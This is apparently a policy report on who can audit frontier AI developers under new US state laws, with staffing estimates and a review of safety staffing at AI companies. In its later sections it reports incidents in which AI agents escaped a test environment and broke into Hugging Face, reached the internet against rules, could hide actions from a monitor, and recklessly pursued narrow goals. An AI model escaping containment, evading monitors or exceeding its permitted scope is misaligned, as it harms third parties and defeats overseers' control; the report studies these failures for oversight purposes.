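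No issuer seems to have published a study showing that people who pass do better or safer work on AI systems. Examiners normally justify a test by surveying practitioners about their tasks and writing questions to match, as engineering examiners did for the software licence in a "professional activities and knowledge study". Such a survey shows that the questions are relevant. To show that the scores predict performance, an issuer would have to follow candidates into work, or give them a practical test such as finding planted faults, and compare the results with their exam scores. It would also have to allow for experience, because experienced people may both pass more easily and work better.

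The ACM task force said past attempts to certify software professionals had been "largely ignored". It thought a test of minimal competence might help only with entry-level jobs and applicants without formal education or experience. A shortage could make employers less sceptical, since a certificate is a quick way to justify hiring someone they would otherwise have rejected. But employers still wouldn't know whether people with the certificate do the job better than people without it.

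## Who is qualified to audit AI developers, and how many there are

From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, so somebody will have to judge whether those auditors are competent. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, say that no criteria or institutions exist yet for certifying AI evaluators. Nobody can therefore count the qualified auditors exactly. It is possible to estimate how much work the new laws would create, but the estimate depends on what an audit covers.

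A compliance audit checks whether a company follows the law and its own safety plan. The auditors read records, interview staff and test internal controls, much as financial auditors do. A risk evaluation also tests the models, for example to see whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. An experienced auditor from an accountancy firm could do much of a compliance audit with a specialist's help, but would be of little use in bringing out a model's hidden abilities.

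### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires compliance audits of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any important departures and assesses its internal controls. According to a column in The Korea Times (2026), this is the first time an American government has required an outside party to check an AI company's safety claims.

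The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Because the requirement applies to the firm, a large accountancy firm could meet it by having hired such specialists for earlier work, while an excellent evaluator who has always worked alone might not qualify.

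The audit provision does not name anyone to approve auditors, so the developer is the first to judge whether its auditor is competent. The audit report must list the people who took part and carry the lead auditor's signature, which officials can check afterwards. Developers may also restrict note-taking and make auditors read documents on the premises. These are reasonable precautions against leaks, but they slow each audit and take more of the auditors' time.

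Unlike the EU's code of practice, the Illinois audit provision has no exception for a developer that cannot find a qualified auditor. A shortage of auditors could still relax the requirement in practice if the developer accepted weaker evidence of competence.

### California's designation and registry

California's governor signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate an auditor as an independent verification organisation (IVO). The agency must write and publish the criteria for designation by 1 January 2028. It must consider whether applicants can assess the risks of an AI system, have staff with "sufficient technical expertise", manage conflicts of interest and stay independent of the companies they assess. Applicants must submit the methods and measurements they propose to use.

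The agency decides what counts as sufficient, and the law sets no date for the first designation. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology, but including them will give their companies a say in who may assess those companies. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation and consider conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's competence.

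Developers do not have to hire an IVO. One reason to do so is that an audit to the agency's standards can count as evidence in a lawsuit, though it does not decide the case. An earlier version of the law would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The same record shows that legislators first gave the job of designating IVOs to the Attorney General, then to a new commission and finally to the existing agency, which is why published accounts of the law differ.

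Under the other law, AB 1405, registration is compulsory. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct an audit of the AI controls needed to comply with California law without first registering with the same agency. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must supply business details, any certifications they hold, a description of up to 500 words and their operating procedure, including the standards they apply. They don't have to pass an examination or show any minimum experience.

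Once registered, an auditor must make sure the people on each audit "collectively possess" the necessary knowledge and skills. The agency may add its own competence standards and can remove an auditor that breaks the rules. Unless it adds standards, it will mostly learn about incompetent auditors from complaints about completed audits.

Licensed accountants and their firms have an easier route, because the law treats them as meeting its rules on competence and independence if they follow their own professional standards, which also require competence and due care. This could increase the supply of auditors quickly, because accountancy already has trained staff and a disciplinary system. But an accounting licence doesn't show that its holder can judge a test of an AI model's knowledge of biological weapons. As a safeguard, the state's accountancy board could punish accountants who take on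 work they don't understand.

### Connecticut and the proposed laws

Connecticut is starting with a pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five independent verification organizations, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's (2026) analysis of the bill. The pilot begins on 1 July 2027, according to BABL AI, a company that sells AI audits. Kalkar and colleagues say the organizations will assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state. With at most five to approve, the department could examine each one closely.

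| Enacted law | What shows expertise | Who decides | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of engaging frontier safety specialists | The developer, at first | 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Qualifications, technical staff and proposed methods | Government Operations Agency | Criteria due by 1 January 2028; use is voluntary |
| California AB 1405 | A team with the necessary skills; no test to register | The auditor, subject to complaints and any added standards | 1 January 2029 |
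| Connecticut pilot | State approval | Department of Consumer Protection | 1 July 2027 |

Two proposals would demand much more. The federal FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would have the Department of Commerce license IVOs to assess the largest developers every six months. The IVOs would judge whether a company's safety practices are good enough, whereas Illinois mainly measures companies against their own promises. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reported on 13 November that the bill was unlikely to pass in the current Congress. If an equivalent federal law did pass, Illinois could let developers comply with it instead, to avoid auditing the same company twice.

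The Massachusetts proposal is part of the Mass Wins Act, which was still in conference in the state legislature when Irwin wrote. It would require an annual compliance audit and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Irwin identifies a lack of people with the right skills as the main barrier to such a system.

### How many auditors the laws would need

The amount of work depends on the number of companies, the number of audits and the size of each one. The following estimate is only an illustration, and it rests on these assumptions:

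- The law covers six companies, the number that UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists as signatories of a White House agreement on independent evaluations. Some of them might not meet a particular law's threshold.
- A compliance audit takes six people ten weeks, or 60 person-weeks.
- A risk evaluation takes 12 people eight weeks, or 96 person-weeks, and covers one model.
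- An auditor works 44 weeks a year and spends 33 of them on audits. The rest goes on training, administration and keeping methods up to date.

The number of full-time auditors is then the number of companies × (annual compliance audits per company × 60 + annual risk evaluations per company × 96) / 33.

| Yearly work per company | Calculation | Auditors needed |
|---|---|---|
| One compliance audit, as in Illinois | 6 × 60 / 33 | 11 |
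| Two risk evaluations, roughly the FRONTIER Act's frequency | 6 × 192 / 33 | 35 |
| One audit and three evaluations, as proposed in Massachusetts | 6 × 348 / 33 | 63 |
| The same, with two models in each evaluation round | 6 × 636 / 33 | 116 |

The difference is even larger for specialists in AI safety. Suppose two of the six people on a compliance audit must be specialists, and everyone on a risk evaluation must be. Illinois would then need about four specialists, and the Massachusetts schedule about 56. A shortage of specialists could therefore make the Massachusetts schedule impossible while leaving the Illinois audits largely unaffected.

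The least certain assumption is the size of a risk evaluation. In one small review, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They worked from 21 July to 11 August 2026, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. That is about six person-weeks for one safeguard, and the assumed evaluation is 16 times as large. A thorough examination of a company's models, security and safeguards could easily need that much work, but a narrower one would not.

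The number of evaluators needed also depends on when models are released. If all six companies released a model in the same eight weeks, they would need 72 evaluators at once, although the evaluations would occupy only about 52 people on average over the year. If fewer than 72 were available, some developers would have to delay their releases or the evaluators would have to spend less time on each model.

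These figures leave out ordinary companies that use AI. Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to examine risky uses as well, such as software that screens job applicants. That would require far more auditors, many of whom would need to know about employment, education or healthcare rather than frontier models. The researchers belong to organisations that work on AI evaluation and could benefit from a larger market. Still, an audit of the underlying model would miss many problems in how an employer uses it.

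### The people available

Few people have done this work inside a frontier AI company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessors. Under the assumptions above, six full-time auditors could supply 198 person-weeks a year. That would easily cover an Illinois audit of Anthropic, but only 57 per cent of the work on the Massachusetts schedule.

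Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks that six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would leave some things unreviewed. He also thinks Anthropic's comparison with resident bank examiners is flattering, because large banks get teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades.

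Small teams can still find serious faults. The two researchers at OpenAI discovered several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood have not verified this. It is harder to show that no faults remain, which is closer to what an auditor claims by signing a favourable report. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that its earlier work with developers was an audit or meaningful oversight.

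Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the relevant skills, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical questions and the related ones about how a company governs itself. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs standards for AI audits, expects that the problem can be overcome with "a strong, concerted effort". Both could be right, since few people have experience but many engineers and auditors could learn.

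Developers are partly responsible for auditors' lack of experience. Outsiders can learn to examine a frontier AI company only if one lets them in, and Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers restrict evaluators' access and allow very little time for tests. Better access would let more people gain experience. Larger firms are also entering the market, and Anthropic has partnered with the consultancy Accenture to create an evaluation practice. Accenture could probably assign plenty of staff, but not all of them would start with experience of frontier models.

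Governments need the same people. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety rules wanted 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit alone, more than the 63 auditors estimated for the Massachusetts schedule. Britain's AI Security Institute has already hired from the leading developers. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, would develop evaluation frameworks and standards under the FRONTIER Act. CAISI would need experts for this even if private IVOs did all the assessments.

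Staff losses at a government institute could do more damage than losses at a private auditor. An IVO that loses its best evaluator to a developer can turn down its next contract, but if CAISI loses the person who knows how to judge evaluation methods, private auditors will keep working under less competent supervision. Salary caps and political changes make it harder for a government to keep such people, and Kalkar and colleagues cite both as reasons why a body outside government might be better at deciding who qualifies as an IVO.

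### Competence against independence

The people best placed to find an AI developer's mistakes have often worked for one. Kalkar and colleagues say the pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with frontier companies' staff and contractors. They cite Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who found that evaluators and company employees often share social networks and "similar schools of thought" about AI risk. A former employee knows which records to ask for but may share the assumption that led her old colleagues to miss a fault.

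*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that many important details should stay confidential and that interpreting them takes expert judgement. The public therefore has to rely on these auditors to see and understand what it can't, and would still need their expertise if everything were published.

Independence rules differ greatly in how many experts they exclude. Under AB 1405, an auditor may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company with material responsibility for what the audit covers. Suppose that 30 of 60 qualified evaluators left an AI developer in the past year, five from each of six companies. Even if all 30 had held such responsibility, this rule would exclude only five of them from any one audit. A rule that barred recent employees of any developer from all audits would exclude all 30.

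The narrower rule is probably better while auditors are scarce, but it raises a concern about trade secrets. According to CNA, companies fear that evaluators could take their secrets to rivals, and an evaluator who has just left a competitor would especially worry them. Confidentiality agreements and secure rooms can reduce the risk. Banning auditors from joining a competitor after an audit would also help, but it might deter good engineers from becoming auditors.

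An early version of California's AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law only forbids individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit, according to CalMatters. The looser rule makes auditing more attractive as a career step, but auditors who hope to join the company afterwards have a reason to avoid displeasing it.

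Money can compromise independence even if nobody on the audit has worked for the developer. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that, under current IVO proposals, developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Illinois and California forbid payments that depend on the result, but a developer could still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the rating it wanted from one credit rating agency could go to another.

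Scarcity could help a strict auditor. If only three firms were qualified, a developer would have trouble replacing one that criticised it. But this works only if the law defines competence firmly enough to stop the developer from hiring an unqualified fourth firm, which the Illinois wording might not do.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay into a compulsory fund, whose administrator would choose the IVO for each assessment. The Institute for Law & AI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged the risk. Insurers would need experts to judge that risk, and would probably recruit them from the same small pool. The fund has the advantage of changing who hires the evaluators without disqualifying any of them.

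Independence also depends on what auditors may publish. In the OpenAI pilot, METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently reveal what OpenAI had removed. Anthropic has since let METR publish without its approval, subject to limited redactions. According to UA.News, METR may describe the nature of those redactions and say whether it agrees with them. But the blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted some of the key findings behind METR's conclusions in a report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Readers could not fully check those conclusions, so they had to trust METR's competence.

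### ISO/IEC 42006

ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies' AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds AI-specific requirements, including on auditor competence, to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Accreditation bodies can use it to decide whether a certification body is fit to do this work.

An auditor working under ISO/IEC 42006 would check how a developer manages its testers' competence, but would not normally rerun their tests to see whether they had missed a dangerous ability. Accreditation under the standard is therefore better evidence that an auditor is qualified for a compliance audit like the one in Illinois than for the risk evaluations proposed in Massachusetts.

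Kalkar and colleagues suggest drawing on the standard when deciding who may be an IVO, but they also want direct evidence that evaluators evaluate well.

### Testing evaluators without telling them

Forensic laboratories use proficiency tests, in which examiners analyse samples whose correct answers the organisers already know. Kalkar and colleagues propose similar tests for AI evaluators, run by an accredited body. Where possible, that body would hide the tests among real work, because an announced test cannot show how evaluators perform on an ordinary day.

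A developer could test an evaluation team by giving it a model secretly trained to conceal a harmless skill, such as solving a particular kind of puzzle. The team passes if it finds the skill. An evaluator who reports that the model can't solve the puzzles has made the same kind of mistake as one who misses a model's knowledge of weapons.

Full-scale blind tests would take a lot of evaluators' time. The Massachusetts schedule would involve 18 risk evaluations a year across six companies. Adding two evaluations with planted skills would take 192 person-weeks, or nearly six full-time evaluators, and two results a year would show little about how often evaluators miss things. Planting several small faults in a real evaluation, such as an altered log or a disabled alarm, would take less time, provided somebody removed them before the company relied on the system. Developers would have to cooperate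 and keep the test secret from evaluators who work alongside their staff.

The same proposal includes a certificate for individual evaluators, with periodic recertification. Kalkar and colleagues suggest modelling it on the AI governance certificate from the privacy association IAPP, and mention another IAPP certificate, which holders must renew every two years. An evaluator's certificate should depend mainly on the blind tests, which would be much better evidence of skill at testing models than IAPP's multiple-choice examination.

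An IVO's designation would also cover only certain types of work, as a notified body's does under the EU's AI Act. If no organisation had all the skills needed, several could work together, with one accountable for the result. Designation by type of work makes the shortage look worse, because each type has fewer qualified organisations than the whole field. But it would stop organisations from qualifying for an audit on a general reputation for AI expertise, without the skills that audit needs.

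After an IVO was designated, officials would inspect some of its assessments at random, some because they had the most serious consequences, and some because they had prompted credible complaints. The IVO would have to redo unsupported work at its own expense, and serious or repeated failures would stop it from taking new assignments.

### Starting before there are enough auditors

None of this exists yet, so a law that required all of it immediately would leave developers with nobody to hire. Kalkar and colleagues propose raising the requirements in stages. At first, an organisation would have to show technical knowledge, knowledge of the area it assesses, and documented ways of checking its own work. Once researchers had established which evaluation methods are reliable, IVOs would have to use them.

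Individuals could also earn accreditation in stages. People without full accreditation might check records or repeat tests, while only fully accredited evaluators could plan the assessment, interpret the results and sign the report. How much this helps depends on how fast the trainees work and how much supervision they need. Suppose each accredited evaluator supervises two trainees who work at half her speed, and each trainee takes up a fifth of her time. Together they produce 0.6 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.6 times as much as she would alone. The Massachusetts schedule would then need 35 specialists and 70 trainees instead of 56 specialists. But if the trainees worked at only a fifth of her speed, the three together would produce no more than she would alone.

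Even in that case the trainees would gain experience, so the arrangement could be a worthwhile investment. But it could become permanent because unaccredited staff are cheaper. A fixed date after which trainees may no longer do certain work would reduce this risk, particularly if the authority refused a second extension, as England's building regulator did.

The government could do some of the assessments while private IVOs build up their capacity. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are preparing a federal bill that would take this approach, Jacobs told the publication Transformer, but they have not yet released the text. Public evaluators could concentrate on tests that need secret information about weapons, and leave private auditors to check companies' controls. States would find it harder to take part because they have smaller budgets.

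Kalkar and colleagues think the body that designates IVOs should not also carry out evaluations, because of the conflict of interest. If CAISI did both, it would be judging organisations that might soon take over its work, and it might set their standards too high to keep the work or too low to get rid of it. Separate teams within the government could reduce the conflict, but each would need its own experts. The transition would then help only if the government could recruit evaluators whom private auditors would not have hired, for example by retraining its own cybersecurity and weapons specialists.

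## Staffing of safety work inside frontier AI companies

Outside evaluators usually examine a frontier AI company for a few weeks at a time. Its own employees vet the training tasks, run tests and respond to alarms at night, so their numbers and competence probably matter more for everyday safety. Outsiders know little about either. The companies publish goals for their safety work but have declined to say how many people do it. The most detailed accounts of who was monitoring what come from reports on the accidents of 2026.

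### What the companies promise

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment (making sure models don't cause harm on their own) and policy. Anthropic expects many of them to need large efforts across the company. But under these goals Anthropic is committed only to results, so it can decide how many people to assign and what they must know.

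OpenAI has two standing bodies for safety decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from different parts of the company, assesses what the most capable models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate, then advises the company's leadership. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. OpenAI's commitment to having these roles ensures that somebody looks at each decision, but not that the people in them have enough time or knowledge.

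OpenAI made its most specific promises after an accident in July 2026. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) were taking a test of hacking ability inside OpenAI when they escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes new rules for the staff who respond to alarms. Automated monitors now page researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. The most severe alerts go out at any hour, and OpenAI expects responders to these alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

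A company that promises to respond at any hour needs a minimum number of staff. Keeping one position staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week. Someone who works 40 hours a week for 44 weeks a year averages about 34 hours a week over the year, so each position needs five people. OpenAI mentions safety, security and research teams in its rule, and one position for each would take 15 people. People on call can sleep between alerts, so a smaller rota could in theory cover the same hours, but they might then have to assess an alert at 4 a.m. after a full day's work. OpenAI does not give a staffing number in its summary.

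The rule's best feature is that work stops if the responders can't tell whether an alarm is real, so a shortage of competent responders delays OpenAI's research. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it pages don't answer. Under the EU's code of practice, by contrast, a developer that can't find outside evaluators may go ahead with less evidence.

Under the rule, responders could still decide too quickly that an alarm is false. Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed sound warnings about training tasks even without a 30-minute limit. OpenAI could check for this by having a second person re-examine a sample of dismissed alarms.

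These promises don't prevent a company from changing its mind. Olson (2026) recalls in the column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that OpenAI announced a "Superalignment team" in 2023 and promised 20 per cent of its computing power for safety research. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year. A British nuclear site that wanted to disband a safety team would first have to show that the remaining staff could do the team's work, and the regulator could halt the change.

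### Counting the safety staff

Olson asked the leading companies how many people they employ to work on safety. When they declined to answer, she turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3 per cent of the companies' more than 11,000 employees.

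Glass.ai defined safety work broadly, according to Mint's version of the column, to include making models follow human values, keeping them secure and preventing harm to users' mental health. The firm also counted people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Some of these people are not really employees, which would make the count too high, but the firm could easily have missed anyone whose public profile doesn't mention safety.

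OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the figures were too low, but none offered its own. xAI did not respond. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 safety staff "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of the work of all its key teams. This objection is reasonable, since an engineer who repairs a defective training task is doing safety work, whatever her job title. But when safety is part of everyone's job, outsiders can't tell whether staff have enough time for it, and the company can't either unless it keeps track.

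Even if Glass.ai missed half of the safety staff, they would make up less than 7 per cent of the workforce. This does not show that the companies are understaffed, because nobody has worked out how many safety staff they need. Olson herself notes that a core team of about a dozen people did most of DeepMind's Nobel Prize-winning work on protein folding, at a company of about 4,000. A small team can do excellent research, but the work of monitoring and review grows with the number of models, tasks and alarms. The number of flagged tasks per reviewer would be a more informative measure of staffing for that work than the number of people with "safety" in their job titles.

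An estimate from September 2025 put the whole AI safety field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical work and 500 in other work such as policy and advocacy. It covered universities, non-profits and government bodies as well as companies, and was based on a list of organisations and guesses about the size of each. The total is probably too low, because many people do safety research at organisations that don't call themselves safety organisations. The estimate put the number of people doing technical safety work at Anthropic at 40, a third of Glass.ai's figure six months later. Hiring may explain part of the difference, but different definitions probably explain more.

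No reliable update seems to exist. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (spring 2026), a review of about three years of published material on hiring, reports finding no figure for the number of people working full time in the field in 2026. The OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026) says that Anthropic was hiring 32 safety and security specialists in July 2026, which would equal more than a quarter of Glass.ai's estimate for the company. That number needs confirmation because the source is an AI-generated summary.

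### What the companies look for

The companies' descriptions of the people they want can be quite loose. When expanding one of its alignment teams in 2025, Anthropic asked for "pragmatic research scientists and engineers with strong experimental skills". This description leaves room for self-taught candidates, but someone could have those skills and still know nothing about containing a model during a test.

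*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis of the job board run by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, in which nearly half of the jobs at AI companies asked for information security skills. The board selects the jobs it lists, so the share among all vacancies could differ. Few training programmes for newcomers to AI safety teach information security.

The best description of how employers choose candidates comes from MATS Research, which trains people for careers in AI safety. In late 2025 it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from across the field. They trusted the word of someone they knew who had worked directly with the candidate more than they trusted credentials, interviews or publications. They found ordinary academic references of little use because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

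A good reference of this kind resembles the rail industry's workplace assessments. Someone competent has watched the candidate do the job for months and can say whether she notices her own mistakes. But a railway assessor compares the driver with a written standard, and another assessor can repeat the comparison. The person who recommends a researcher uses his own standard, and his recommendation carries weight only with employers who know him. A capable engineer in Nairobi who has never worked with anyone in this network cannot get one. The company also ends up hiring people who learned from the same few mentors and may therefore overlook the same things.

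Some employers wanted to watch candidates for longer, because a three-month fellowship often can't show whether someone works well independently or only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials so they could assess four or five times as many people. Both could be right, because a short trial might be enough for a job with a supervisor nearby but would be poor evidence for someone who will have to respond to alarms alone.

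Some safety staff do research, and others put safety measures into products. A change that makes a model refuse more harmful requests may also make it worse at coding or following instructions. According to the interviews, people can learn to balance these effects only inside a frontier AI company, and they need the skills of a senior software engineer first. The companies therefore fill many of the product posts with their own engineers, who already know the systems. Filling these posts depends less on the number of outside applicants than on whether managers will release good engineers from other teams.

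### Many applicants, few supervisors

There is no shortage of people who want to work on AI safety. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, according to unpublished research by the paper's author.

Interviews by MATS Research suggest that the shortage is of people who can supervise newcomers. Each senior researcher can train only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops. Organisations without spare supervisors hire only people who can work independently from the start, and those people are rare. Juniors then can't get the experience they need to become independent. Some organisations had money for more staff but still could not grow safely.

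Higher pay does little to fix this shortage of experience in the short run. If Anthropic outbids a non-profit for a senior researcher, it gains a supervisor, but the number in the field stays the same. However, some of the larger organisations in the interviews had the capacity to take on more people, though internal headcount rules prevented them from hiring. Managers there could have solved the problem by approving the posts.

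A supervision shortage is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. MATS Research describes its findings as impressions from interviews, and because it raises money to train researchers, it could benefit from the conclusion that the field needs more training. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reaches the same conclusion but relies heavily on those interviews, so it adds less support than a separate study would. It also cites research by BlueDot, another training organisation. The paper's author had been in the field for only four months and warns that a few organisations supply most of the published information. Nobody seems to have measured how long posts stay empty, or how many juniors a senior researcher can supervise before their work suffers.

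### How fast 100 seniors could multiply

The number of juniors each senior person can supervise could limit how fast a field grows. Suppose a field has 100 senior people, each of whom trains two juniors for three years, and 70 per cent of the juniors then become seniors. That adds 100 × 2 × 0.7 = 140 seniors, for a total of 240. The average growth rate is (240 / 100)^(1/3) − 1, or about 34 per cent a year, assuming no seniors leave.

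| Change to the assumptions | Seniors at the end | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 after three years | 34% |
| One junior each instead of two | 170 after three years | 19% |
| Half of the juniors finish | 200 after three years | 26% |
| A tenth of the original seniors leave each year | 213 after three years | 29% |
| Training takes five years | 240 after five years | 19% |

The row with departures assumes that the 73 seniors who remain after three years have taken over their former colleagues' trainees, so each would supervise almost three people instead of two.

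The number of seniors grows by an average of 34 per cent a year, which is fast by the standards of most professions, but all of the growth comes at the end of a three-year training period. Until the first trainees qualify, the field has only its original 100 seniors, who spend part of their time teaching. If work doubled every year, there would be eight times as much after three years. Each of the 240 seniors would then face more than three times as much work as each of the original 100 did, although juniors could take some of it.

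Giving each senior a third trainee might barely speed this up. If the extra load cut the share who finish from 70 to 50 per cent, 100 seniors would produce 150 new ones instead of 140, and the number of people who spent up to three years in training without qualifying would rise from 60 to 150. An employer desperate for staff might pass some of those 150 anyway.

The number of fellows makes the problem look worse. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety. If 80 per cent of 2,000 fellows did so and each needed three years of supervision, they would occupy 800 senior people, each supervising two fellows. The whole field had only about 1,100 people in 2025, most of them presumably not senior. Some fellows are already experienced and would need less help, and other programmes may place a smaller share of their fellows than MATS does. Even so, the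 field could probably absorb only a fraction of them as trainees.

Training more juniors is therefore unlikely to relieve the shortage soon. Recruiting senior people from related fields would work faster, particularly in security, where many engineers have years of relevant experience. Employers could also split up the supervisor's job. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. If managers took over planning, feedback and progress checks, senior researchers could spend their limited time on technical judgement. But managers are also scarce, so this would help only if employers can find them.

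### Warnings at OpenAI

The Hugging Face intrusion is a useful case for judging whether more safety staff would have prevented an accident, because OpenAI has described what its people noticed beforehand.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet against the rules | Leaders of the later incident response were unaware of how much this mattered |
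| 27 June | A monitoring alert, which responders traced to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 5 July | Signs that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service | Responders took the service offline and closed known weaknesses; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity in the same service | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations, and the next day found a link to Hugging Face |

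The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, after the first three of these warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. More monitoring staff might help with missed warnings, but people did notice something in May and again in June, so OpenAI also needed a way to get what they knew to someone who understood it and could stop the work.

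OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. Its public summary says some early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, which is slightly franker than the "could" in its technical report.

The advice of 27 June and its result do not show that OpenAI was short of staff. The people on call might have had too many alerts that night, lacked a colleague who understood how agents behave, or followed instructions that set too high a threshold for stopping a run. They might also have made a sensible decision with what they knew. The summary does not give the number of people on call, their experience or their training.

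According to OpenAI's technical report, agents can misbehave in ways that don't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and recognising this can take specialists in alignment, safety, security and post-training (the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour). A security engineer might correctly fix the vulnerability an agent used without asking why independent agents were cooperating. The team as a whole therefore needs to cover these specialties, which a group of security engineers would not do, however skilled they were. OpenAI is now specifying which teams must respond to such incidents, and who may pause a run or approve restarting it.

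OpenAI also had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring knowing how this incident unfolded. An earlier page would also have helped only if the responders had acted on it, and on 27 June they let the run continue.

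The outside investigation can't settle these questions. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for preventing another incident. The researchers had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems they considered unreliable, but this is evidence about their own capacity, not OpenAI's.

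### Checks and reviews at Anthropic

In the three incidents with its outside partner, Anthropic relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it used automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Sampling saves a lot of work but easily misses rare events. If something goes wrong in three transcripts and reviewers check a random tenth of the total, the chance that they miss all three is about 0.9³, or 73 per cent. Anthropic does not give its sample sizes in its account, so these figures are only illustrative. Checking every transcript with an automated monitor would remove the sampling problem, but somebody would still have to judge whatever it flagged.

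Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices. The most relevant to staffing are these:

- Testers should verify the isolation of the environment before every evaluation.
- They should have the model look for weaknesses in the environment first, under close human supervision.
- They should confirm that the task can be solved in principle, since models that face an impossible task are more likely to look for a way around it.
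- A monitor should watch the model throughout, stop the run if it leaves the permitted scope, and alert a person.

Each practice adds work, and a small evaluator might need an engineer for the environment, a subject specialist to confirm that the tasks are solvable, and someone to answer alerts. The published practices specify the checks but set no qualifications for the people who do them. The test for the hypothetical approver, who had to find planted leaks, would suit the first practice well, because a tester could read through a configuration file without understanding it and still report it as verified.

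Anthropic has partly chosen to wait for its reviewers. It paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and at the end of August some had still not been manually reviewed. It is also tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Reviewers should then dismiss fewer valid warnings, but they may spend longer on each warning, and the queue could grow.

Anthropic attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models' behaviour: reckless pursuit of a narrow goal, and motivated reasoning about whether the systems they attacked were real. It does not blame a staff shortage, although its training environments outgrew its review process.

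### The 150 product engineers

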